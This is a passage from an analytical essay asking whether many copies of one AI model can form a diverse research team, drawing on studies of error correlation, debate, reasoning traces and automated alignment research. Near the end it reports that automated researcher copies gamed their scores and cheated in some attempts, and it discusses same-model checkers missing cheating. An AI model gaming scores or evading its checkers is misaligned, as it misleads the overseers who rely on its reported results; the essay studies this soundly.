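Their full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models chose and the probability they gave each option. It is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy implies, and 1 for models that always agree with complete confidence. The formula for team size requires the error correlation, which is a different quantity.

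Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training may make behaviour more uniform across different companies' models as well as within one model. They describe their analysis of the causes as preliminary.

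In the same study, nine models also judged whether other models' answers were right. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against the smaller Qwen's 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. The problem is probably worse when one model plays both author and critic, because the two characters share the same weights. A laboratory that needs one member to catch another's errors therefore has more reason to pay for a second model than one that only needs suggestions.

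These findings weaken the case for a panel of different models as well as for a panel of characters. The sceptic's argument largely holds, because a developer that added its competitors' models would still have far fewer independent researchers than its total headcount.

### When somebody can check the answer

Nearly all of these experiments were judgment tasks, in which the questions had known answers but the teams couldn't look them up and had to vote or talk. This is a hard test for characters because a vote discards a correct answer that only one member finds. Suppose the assistant finds the solution to a problem 1% of the time. Twenty samples will include it about 18% of the time. If one of 20 characters finds it 30% of the time and the others are no better than the assistant, the panel's answers will include it about 42% of the time. A majority vote would almost certainly fail in both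 cases, but a laboratory that could test each answer would find the solution more than twice as often with the characters.

AgentVerse, one of the debate methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, runs the programs its agents write and shows them the results. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 85.6% of the problems on one programming benchmark, compared with 78.1% for a step-by-step answer and less than 74% for every other debate method. On a second programming benchmark, it did slightly worse than a step-by-step answer. Its success on the first may also be due more to testing the programs than to using several agents, because a single assistant could test and fix its own programs.

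Choi and colleagues imitated a perfect checker by making every agent that reached the right answer keep it. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%, depending on the form of debate, compared with 76.9% for the simple vote. This result shows how much the ordinary debates lost when agents abandoned correct answers, but not that debate is a good way to search. With a perfect checker, a laboratory could skip the debate and sample answers until one passed, which would seldom take long on multiple-choice questions.

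A proper test for search would use problems whose solutions are easy to check but almost impossible to guess, such as proofs or working programs. It would compare 1,000 attempts by the assistant with one attempt by each of 1,000 characters, and count the problems each group solved at least once. The problems would have to be hard, because on the school mathematics problems that Karouzos and colleagues used, 16 attempts were enough to find nearly all the solutions, which leaves characters almost nothing to add. The closest existing evidence comes from the fitness products, where the characters beat repeated samples, but nobody checked whether any of the products would work.

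## Is the inner dialogue of reasoning models a team at work?

In the debates described so far, each member was a separate copy of a model. Reasoning models sometimes write something like a debate on their own. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". In its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, it proposed a new version and then objected: "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original." Later it rejected another version because one of the words doesn't exist.

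In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) call a trace like this a society of thought. (A different Kim led the study of correlated errors.) They argue that reasoning models do better partly because they simulate an exchange among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. If they are right, a laboratory that runs a reasoning model already has a small team in every copy, without writing any persona prompts. That would also count against the concentration objection, because the training that produced these voices is a kind of post-training.

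### How much conversation is in a trace?

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary assistants. The most useful comparisons are between models that share a base model, R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with an assistant version of Qwen 2.5. The assistants also had to reason aloud, so that every model produced a reasoning trace.

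Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often four behaviours appeared in the traces. Question-answering is a question followed later by its answer. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea, assumption or approach. A conflict is a disagreement or correction, as in "Wait, that can't be right". A reconciliation combines conflicting views.

Longer traces have more room for all of these behaviours, so Kim and colleagues also made comparisons that account for length. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much larger a share of the reasoning model's traces contained each behaviour more than once.

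| Behaviour | R1, average count | V3, average count | R1's lead over V3, allowing for length | QwQ's lead over Qwen, allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 6.7 | 3.1 | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 3.5 | 1.1 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 2.0 | 0.6 | 19.1 | 34.4 |

R1's lead over V3 in conflict is too small to distinguish from zero. Its traces contain about twice as many disagreements as V3's, but they are also much longer. Conflict is the behaviour that most clearly separates a debate from someone asking themselves questions, so this is a weak point in the case for R1. QwQ's lead is large on all four behaviours.

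The judge also looked for 12 roles that researchers use to describe how people behave in groups. The reasoning models often asked for information, agreed and disagreed, while the assistants rarely did. But both reasoning models averaged 0.00 for solidarity, which includes praising or helping another member, and for antagonism, which includes putting one down. More than half of the negative emotion counted was "tension", a category that includes expressing uncertainty. Someone working alone also asks questions and has doubts, but has nobody to praise or put down. A very businesslike team might leave the same record, so we can't tell from these counts whether the trace has several speakers.

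### What counts as a perspective?

The judge also counted the perspectives in each trace. The reasoning models averaged about 2.9 and the assistants about 1.4, according to *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a forum review that estimated these figures from a chart. The judge filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective and described that perspective's expertise. The perspectives in the reasoning models' traces differed more from one another than those in the assistants' traces did, both in expertise and in four of the Big Five personality traits. The exception was conscientiousness, because nearly all of them were diligent.

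To test the judge, Kim and colleagues took transcripts of 1,196 public debates with two to eight participants, removed the names and ran the speeches together. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The personality scores had no comparable test, and according to the forum review they should be treated as interesting but not definitive.

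So the judge can tell speakers apart when a text has several. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this doesn't show that it reports only one when there is only one. Its instructions make it quite likely to report too many, because they list "wait", "let me check", corrections and a move from calculation to verification as possible signs of a new perspective. A bookkeeper who adds up a column of figures and then checks the total could count as two people. Researchers could measure how often the judge makes this mistake by giving it transcripts of people solving problems aloud on their own.

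One published example illustrates the difficulty. R1 had to work out how many distinct kinds of hydrogen atom the product of a series of chemical reactions would have. The judge found five perspectives in R1's trace: a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions, a visualiser, a sceptical verifier and a strategist. These are mostly stages of the work, and a single chemist would go through all of them. The judge also attributed the line "But with two equivalents, likely two additions" to the verifier, though it repeats a point from the planner's previous turn.

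V3 answered the same problem in a single voice and got it wrong, calling its answer "a reasonable estimate". So R1's inner dialogue may well be a better way to reason, even if a single reasoner produces all of it.

### Turning up one feature

Conversation and accuracy could go together without one causing the other. R1's traces averaged about six conflicts on graduate-level science questions and only 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions, so difficulty affects how much conversation a trace contains. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much conversation contributes to accuracy. Their full paper attributes more than 20% of accuracy to social behaviours, directly or through habits such as checking, while their abstract on Google's research site attributes over 60% of the reasoning models' advantage to these behaviours. The two figures may measure slightly different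 things, but neither can show what would happen if the conversation changed and everything else stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues therefore intervened in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small distilled version of R1. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in one of its middle layers into 32,768 features. For each feature, a language model read about 50 passages in which the feature was active and judged whether each was conversational. The researchers picked a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" and seems to mark surprise or realisation. About 66% of its passages were judged conversational, a higher share than for 99% of the other features.

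Steering means changing this pattern while the model writes:

new activity = old activity + strength × the feature's pattern

The calculation happens again at every word or word fragment. A positive strength makes the model write as if the feature were more active, and a negative strength suppresses the feature.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, the model got 27.1% right without steering, 54.8% with a steering strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent with positive steering and less frequent with negative steering.

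To check whether any disturbance of this kind would have helped, Kim and colleagues steered the model with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, trying each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did about four percentage points better on average. This is some evidence that conversation matters, but four points is far less than the gain of nearly 28 points from the surprise feature. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because only the conversational features had to be ones that tend to be active near the start of a sentence. Features that start new sentences might also start new attempts at the puzzle, whether or not they have anything to do with conversation.

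### More debate or more attempts?

The negative steering results fit poorly with the idea that clashing perspectives caused the improvement. Allowing for length, positive steering added about 1.1 conflicts and 1.2 perspective shifts per trace, and negative steering removed about 1.3 and 1.0. Although these changes were similar in size, positive steering raised accuracy by 27.7 points and negative steering lowered it by only 3.3. The number of times the model checked a result against the target changed less evenly than the amount of debate, rising by 5.8 under positive steering and falling by 2.3 under negative steering. Questions and answers followed a similar pattern. This suggests that checking matters more than conflict, unless the puzzles the model still solved under negative steering were too easy to need a debate.

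Kim and colleagues' own analysis suggests otherwise. They counted four habits that help with reasoning: checking results, backtracking, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. In their statistical model, only about 22% of the gain in accuracy came through these habits, and the rest came directly from steering. But this "direct" effect includes effects through anything they did not count, such as the number of combinations the model tried.

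That omission could be important. In the published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph and gave an answer containing numbers it wasn't allowed to use. With positive steering, it tried one combination after another, often beginning with "Wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Countdown is a search task, so a model that keeps trying will solve more puzzles even if it never changes its perspective. Kim and colleagues allowed for length when they counted behaviours, but not when they measured the jump from 27.1% to 54.8%. A fairer control would have the unsteered model keep trying until it had written as much as the steered one.

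They also looked for diversity inside the network. Positive steering activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even allowing for length. However, 13 of the 16 expertise features they list as more active after steering concern numbers or mathematics, as one would expect in a trace with more arithmetic. One feature appears in the personality list as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and in the expertise list as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". Both lists show the same increase for it, so a single change counted towards both kinds of diversity. The mathematical description is much more plausible for an arithmetic puzzle.

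The forum review raises the more general objection that some unknown process inside the model might produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning. In that case, steering would increase the dialogue and improve the reasoning, but the dialogue would not cause the improvement.

### Teaching a model with dialogues

Kim and colleagues then tested whether training produces conversation even when conversation isn't rewarded. They used reinforcement learning to train a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common. Perspective shifts also increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to find answers with fewer of them.

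At step 40 the model was listing combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", and the judge found two distinct personas. Kim and colleagues treat the word "we" as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group. This is weak evidence, because mathematicians commonly write "we" when working alone.

Reconciliation hardly grew during this training. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the approaches compete rather than combine. Competition is enough for Countdown, where an arithmetic expression either reaches the target or doesn't. In a judgment task, the laboratory would want the model to combine conflicting views usefully, and this experiment doesn't suggest that rewarding correct answers teaches that. R1 did reconcile views more often than V3, so a larger model with broader training may behave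 differently.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers primed models with 500 worked solutions before reinforcement learning. For one group of models, the solutions were dialogues among two to four characters, such as a methodical mathematician and an intuitive problem solver. For another group, they were step-by-step monologues solving the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model primed with dialogues solved about 38% of puzzles, and the one primed with monologues solved 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 11% and 5% after 70 steps, and 40% and 18% after 150.

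According to the forum review, these training experiments are the best evidence that dialogue directly improves reasoning. The review also reports that an unprimed Qwen model reached only about 6% accuracy after 40 steps. Monologues added about 22 points to that and dialogues another ten, so most of the early gain came from seeing worked solutions of any kind. The unprimed Qwen model eventually caught up with the one primed with dialogues. The two primed Qwen models also ended at almost the same accuracy, while a gap remained between the Llama models. Dialogue therefore helped Qwen learn faster but did little to improve the final model, and the evidence for a lasting advantage comes only from Llama.

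The dialogues also differed from the monologues in more than the number of speakers. One published example asks about two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly discards the pair 2 and 7, the second objects, and the first admits the mistake. In the monologue, the single voice accepts the pair at once. Training on dialogues like this one gives a model examples of catching errors, which monologues like this one lack. To isolate the effect of having several characters, the researchers would need a third set of solutions in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes.

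Two other results suggest that a model learns a procedure from these dialogues. For Llama, the advantage was still large when the researchers merged the characters' words into a single block of reasoning, so separate turns for each speaker may not be necessary. According to the abstract on Google's site, dialogues leading to wrong answers sped up learning compared with training on answers alone, so those dialogues can't have helped by teaching the solutions.

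Models primed with dialogues about Countdown also learned faster than unprimed models on a different task, judging political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. But this test had no group primed with monologues, so any practice in step-by-step reasoning might have helped as much.

### Several members or one careful worker?

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. They point out that some theories of human thought blur this distinction by treating an individual's thinking as an internalised conversation. The forum review warns against concluding that a reasoning model contains several distinct minds.

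A laboratory needs to know whether the voices make different mistakes, not whether they are really a team. The students in Basel gained from arguing against their own first guesses, even though each was only one person. A model that writes "Wait, that can't be right" may benefit in the same way, but the shared-knowledge objection still applies to the voices in its trace.

None of these experiments tested whether the voices err independently. A researcher could test this by stopping a trace where the judge identifies a new voice, having the model finish the problem many times from there, and comparing its mistakes with those it makes when it continues from the previous voice. If the planner and the verifier usually reach the same wrong answers, they should count as one member of the team. Another experiment could replace the verifier's lines with a plain instruction to check the result. If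 accuracy stayed the same, the verifier character would be unnecessary.

A trace may also be an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut off the reasoning of four models at various points and had each model answer eight times from each point. After 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers already agreed almost completely on the safety decision. The rest of the reasoning mostly justified that decision, so a debate written there would play little part in making it. This finding concerns how models respond to possibly harmful requests. A Countdown puzzle is different because the model usually has to work through the sums, but the same method would show how often the later voices in a society of thought change the outcome.

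R1 may be more transparent than most models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints, and R1 did so 95.5% of the time in its reasoning and 72.5% of the time in its final answers. Several other models acknowledged hints in their reasoning but almost never in their answers. A laboratory looking for dissenting views should therefore read the reasoning trace, because the final answer may leave them out.

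### The same debate in every copy

Even if each trace contains a real debate, 1,000 copies may all have the same one. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches and only one works. Before training, each copy tries one approach at random, so a single copy succeeds 10% of the time and 1,000 copies almost always include a success. After training, every copy argues through the same three approaches. A single copy now succeeds 30% of the time, but 1,000 copies do no better because they all try the same approaches. Training has made each trace more varied but the group less varied, so Kim and colleagues' claim about traces is compatible with the sceptic's claim about copies.

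Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training makes a model more reliable but less varied, its score should rise when k is small and fall when k is large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate by 2.1 percentage points for a single attempt and by about 4.8 points for four to 16 attempts, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% for 64 attempts. The report concludes that this training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve and enables it to solve essentially no new ones, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model and a fall of 3.4 points.

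The result fits the earlier finding that base models overtake reward-trained ones when both are given many attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), which credits that finding to Yue and colleagues, also cites work suggesting that this training mainly amplifies behaviour already present in the base model. On that view, the conversational habits that Kim and colleagues saw emerging may have come from the writing of people who argue and correct themselves, and rewards may only have made them more frequent. This agrees with the simulator view, and it means the habits needn't add new knowledge.

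Reinforcement learning reduces variety more on some problems than on others. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, one measure of the variety in a Qwen 2.5 model's solutions fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on school mathematics problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems. This is mildly encouraging for a laboratory, whose problems are more like olympiad problems. Karouzos and colleagues traced most of Olmo 3's loss of variety to earlier stages of training, so reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause of sameness in every model. However, it seldom seems to restore much of the variety that other training has removed.

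Reasoning models also seem to gain little from debating copies of themselves. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates that five debating copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode were equivalent to 1.02 independent members, slightly fewer than the 1.12 for an ordinary assistant. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of the same reasoning model lost some correct answers when they debated but kept them when each revised its work alone.

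Developers can try to preserve variety during training. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes a training objective that makes a model keep rehearsing what it could do before, so that it doesn't abandon old solutions once it finds one that earns rewards. *DyJR* (2026) replays earlier successful responses for a similar purpose. It tests models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics, programming and database queries, where a program can check every answer. It cautions that these tests don't show what would happen in much larger models or on problems without reliable rewards, which include many of the research problems a laboratory would want a team for.

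## What would internal pluralism change in the case against an intelligence explosion?

Even if the laboratory's 1,000 copies were identical, they could do 1,000 different jobs. One could repair a program that loads data while another measured how errors change with a model's size, and it wouldn't matter that they think alike. The sceptic's argument applies when many copies work on the same question, especially what to try next. The sceptic should therefore concede that the number of copies is a fair guide to how much routine work the laboratory can do.

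Internal pluralism would make the workforce more valuable on shared questions, but perhaps only once. A lower error correlation might raise the limit on effective team size from two members to ten, but the limit would be about the same for a million copies as for 1,000. An intelligence explosion needs each round of AI labour to speed up the next, so a fixed stock of characters would help much less than a growing one. The fitness-product experiments give no sign that the stock is growing, since ordinary characters produced slightly fewer combinations with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the much older GPT-4o. Even in a search, the millionth copy adds little if it draws from the same ideas as the first thousand.

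### An explosion of many minds

Evans and colleagues argue that intelligence has always come from interaction among distinct perspectives, so they reject the idea of an intelligence explosion as one enormous mind improving itself. They argue that each earlier explosion created a new social unit rather than a cleverer individual. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing and bureaucracy then moved social intelligence into institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could help run a system of grain accounts without understanding its effect on the economy. Language models continue the series because they learn from the record of people communicating.

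On this account, the next intelligence explosion will involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem might start an internal debate, and a voice in that debate might start a further debate if it got stuck. Agents can also copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results.

Both sides can use this essay. A sceptic can point out that the essay makes progress depend on institutions for agents. Somebody has to design those institutions, so a laboratory can't get an explosion just by starting more copies of a model. A defender can reply that the essay also places a society inside a single model, so one set of weights need not mean one mind. A study summarised by Anthropic gives some evidence that organisation matters, as teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents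 did.

However, neither side learns much about how fast AI would improve. Trillions of interacting agents might improve it faster or more slowly than a single mind would, and the essay offers no estimate. The forecasters the sceptic opposes don't expect a single mind anyway. Chan and colleagues count millions of AI researchers, and Davidson imagines a city of them. They disagree with the sceptic about whether many copies of an AI would work like a group of people.

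The essay's evidence for inner societies is the society-of-thought study, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with Kim and others. According to the essay, conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". The study claimed only that simulated exchanges are part of the reason. This narrower claim is better supported, because the main steering experiment did not control for how long the model kept working. The historical comparison also has a weakness, since language and writing connected people who had seen different things, while the voices in a reasoning trace have no separate experiences.

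### Nine copies on one problem

Anthropic ran a small version of such a laboratory when it set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a safety problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked the copies how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Copies given different starting directions reached 0.97 in five days. Copies without different starting directions converged and made slower progress, but according to Anthropic they still reached almost three times the human score.

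One direction was to use tools for examining a model's internal activity, and another was to give some training examples more weight. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, points out that a human therefore created some of the variety. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues instead had Claude create the variety by writing a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, such as training a model on its own labels, and progress was much worse. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

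To track variety, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated the entropy of the mix:

entropy = −(sum over families of p × log2 p)

Here p is the share of ideas in a family. Two raised to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of families, so 3 bits means eight families in equal use and 0 bits means one. Entropy soon collapsed in the team without different directions, but not in the team with them. This seems to support the view that variety speeds research, though the researchers ran only one team of nine under each condition, so luck could explain part of the difference.

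A later study by some of the same people, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), ran more teams and found no benefit. It reports the work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in which Claude outdid 28 human researchers. In one experiment, teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven shared one human idea, and seven had five different ideas, one per copy.

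The different ideas widened the search at first. Entropy was 1.9 bits (about 3.7 effective families), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8) for teams with a shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits (about 1.3 families). The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but by less than the margin of error.

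The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The first gave the copies vague directions, while the second gave them complete proposals and told each copy to drop its proposal if, after a fair try, something else clearly worked better. In the second, every copy also read the same survey of earlier research and checked a leaderboard before each new attempt. Both studies let copies share their findings, so sharing alone can't explain the different results.

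A team should settle on the best method once it has found it, but some of the convergence seems to have come from habit. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's stated belief, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute such uniformity to the dominant published work on each problem. On two other problems, the copies did change methods once a different one performed better.

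The researchers then had a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reject any proposal it expected a researcher to come up with. This run beat the ordinary one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one run for each problem, this is only a hint that the copies had been overlooking good methods. If they had, a rule for rejecting proposals was enough to get them to try other methods without being given a persona.

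### Casting a research team

Most tests of characters in research cover only the proposal stage. For *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 research topics, mainly from groups of agents running on DeepSeek-V3. In each session a group discussed a topic and produced one proposal, and each kind of group had 50 separate sessions per topic. The table gives the proposals' Vendi scores for two embeddings.

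| Members of the group | First embedding | Second embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers, no leader | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| A senior leader with juniors | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Researchers of mixed seniority | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| No roles | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.6 | 3.6 |

A defender of internal pluralism would probably recruit the team of experts from different fields, but their proposals were less varied than those of agents with no roles. On neuroscience, the experts kept combining multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses. The early-career characters proposed work on memory replay, attention and alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. A language model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher overall than the early-career ones, at 8.50 out of ten compared with 7.88, but rated the early-career proposals as more feasible than those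 from groups with senior members.

Chen, Tong and colleagues blame authority for the loss of variety, but the group with a senior leader came second for variety in their table, which fits this explanation poorly. In a further test without a hierarchy, senior characters were more varied than junior ones, so the researchers blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy. It is safer to conclude that the choice of cast matters and that a list of different specialities doesn't guarantee different proposals. The scores also compare separate sessions, so they measure how much repeated runs of one kind of panel differ, not how much its members differ. A defender of internal pluralism would want a new cast for every session, as in the fitness experiment, but none of the five arrangements had one.

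Larger groups produced only slightly more variety. On a typical topic, 50 proposals from groups of three scored as equivalent to 3.1 distinct ones, and 50 from groups of seven to 3.3. The study emphasises that variety per agent, the score divided by group size, fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The undivided scores are more informative, because each group wrote one proposal whatever its size. Groups whose members first wrote down ideas independently started with more varied proposals than groups that began by talking.

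Other studies report better results for characters. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* found that greater variety among the critic agents made the final proposals more feasible. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes VirSci, a simulated community of scientists whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. That gain is small, given that the team worked best with eight members and five rounds of discussion.

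The sceptic's first step, that varied ideas lead to better research, has good support. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. According to an online summary, they analysed 11,000 attempts and found that agents with more varied initial ideas did better. Performance fell when they changed the prompt to reduce variety, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

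That variety may come from a program's search procedure rather than from a character. *FML-bench* (2025) compared agent programs that used the same language model. Two of them, The AI Scientist and AIDE, explored more widely than Claude Code and got better results. The study suggests that The AI Scientist's variety may come from a search procedure that favours breadth. But *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) ran only the part of The AI Scientist that writes ideas, using GPT-5.4, and found its ideas the least original of any system it measured. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that a program may explore widely when it can act on results and still write conventional proposals when it can't.

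### Copies that differ without playing characters

Suppose every copy of a model remembers that an alloy melts at 1,500°C, when the true figure is 1,540°C. A hundred characters answering from memory will all be about 40 degrees too low. If 100 copies instead each measure the melting point once, with independent errors of typically 20 degrees, their average will typically be off by 20/√100, or two degrees, even if they all answer as the same Assistant. If they share one badly calibrated thermometer, its error will remain in the average, but the laboratory can fix that by buying a second thermometer.

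Measurements, assignments, tools, memories and further training can all make copies of a model differ. In the jailbreak study, each copy began every attempt in a fresh session and relied on a file recording what it had tried and how well each attempt had worked. These files gave the copies different experience, and the shared forum made that experience more alike again. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 23.3% with the forum. This suggests that sharing is worth the loss of independence, but repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than those 6.2 percentage points, so the experiment can't settle the question.

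Further training can also widen the range of one model's ideas. *Night science* is the exploratory part of research, before anyone has a hypothesis to test. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to do this kind of exploration, and its proposals then covered the equivalent of about 1.4 more research paradigms out of seven.

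People can supply the differences too. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, product ideas were among the most varied, with a diversity score of 0.739, when people chose the problems and the AI solved them. An agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder scored only 0.575, evidently because making them bolder pushed them in the same direction.

No study has compared personas with all these methods at equal cost. When the model lacks knowledge, measurement is almost certainly better, because it can correct an error that every persona shares. When the problem is choosing where to start, a persona is little more than an assigned starting point written as a biography, though a laboratory can pick a persona at random without knowing the field.

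The reply to the sceptic therefore holds even if the simulator view is false, because it needs only copies that can follow different instructions and learn from different results. But these differences can take longer to produce. A laboratory can write 1,000 personas in an afternoon, while 1,000 research histories may take months of experiments. Duplicating an experienced copy takes only moments, but it adds no experience that the laboratory didn't already have.

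### Slow experiments and judges who think alike

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that most of the encouraging results come from fast experiments. In the study of ten kinds of bad behaviour, each method had about 30 minutes to train a small model on one processor, and a typical run tested around 150 methods. Divided among five copies, that is 30 tests each, one after another, or 15 hours of training. If each test took five days, the same sequence would take 150 days. A laboratory with enough hardware could run more tests at once, but it would lose much of the benefit of learning from one test before designing the next.

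Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this problem. Harder failures may show up only when a model works for days, so they suggest training a forecaster to predict which experiments are worth running. That could help a lot, but a forecaster trained mainly on familiar approaches may be least reliable on the strange proposals a varied team is meant to produce.

Somebody also has to decide which proposals are good, and more variety among the proposers doesn't correct bad judgment. In one test, a team of copies worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's score came from a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap to perfect performance on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where it did worse than no training. A more varied team might have found a method that worked on all three, but the team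 would have had no reason to prefer it because only one benchmark counted toward the score.

In the April study, the copies found ways to raise their scores that none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out which solutions came from the same language model and how often that model was right. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. One of the best legitimate methods made no clear difference when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in this kind of research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them.

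Research without a reliable score is harder still. *Dolphin* (2025) observes that people or language models can rate an idea's novelty, but only an experiment can show whether it leads to a breakthrough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that both the agents and the people checking them miss, and so produce false confidence. This is more likely when copies of one model do both the research and the checking. In the study of ten kinds of bad behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and another copy of it read the code to see whether it broke the rules. The team found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, but that figure can't include cheating that the model doesn't recognise.
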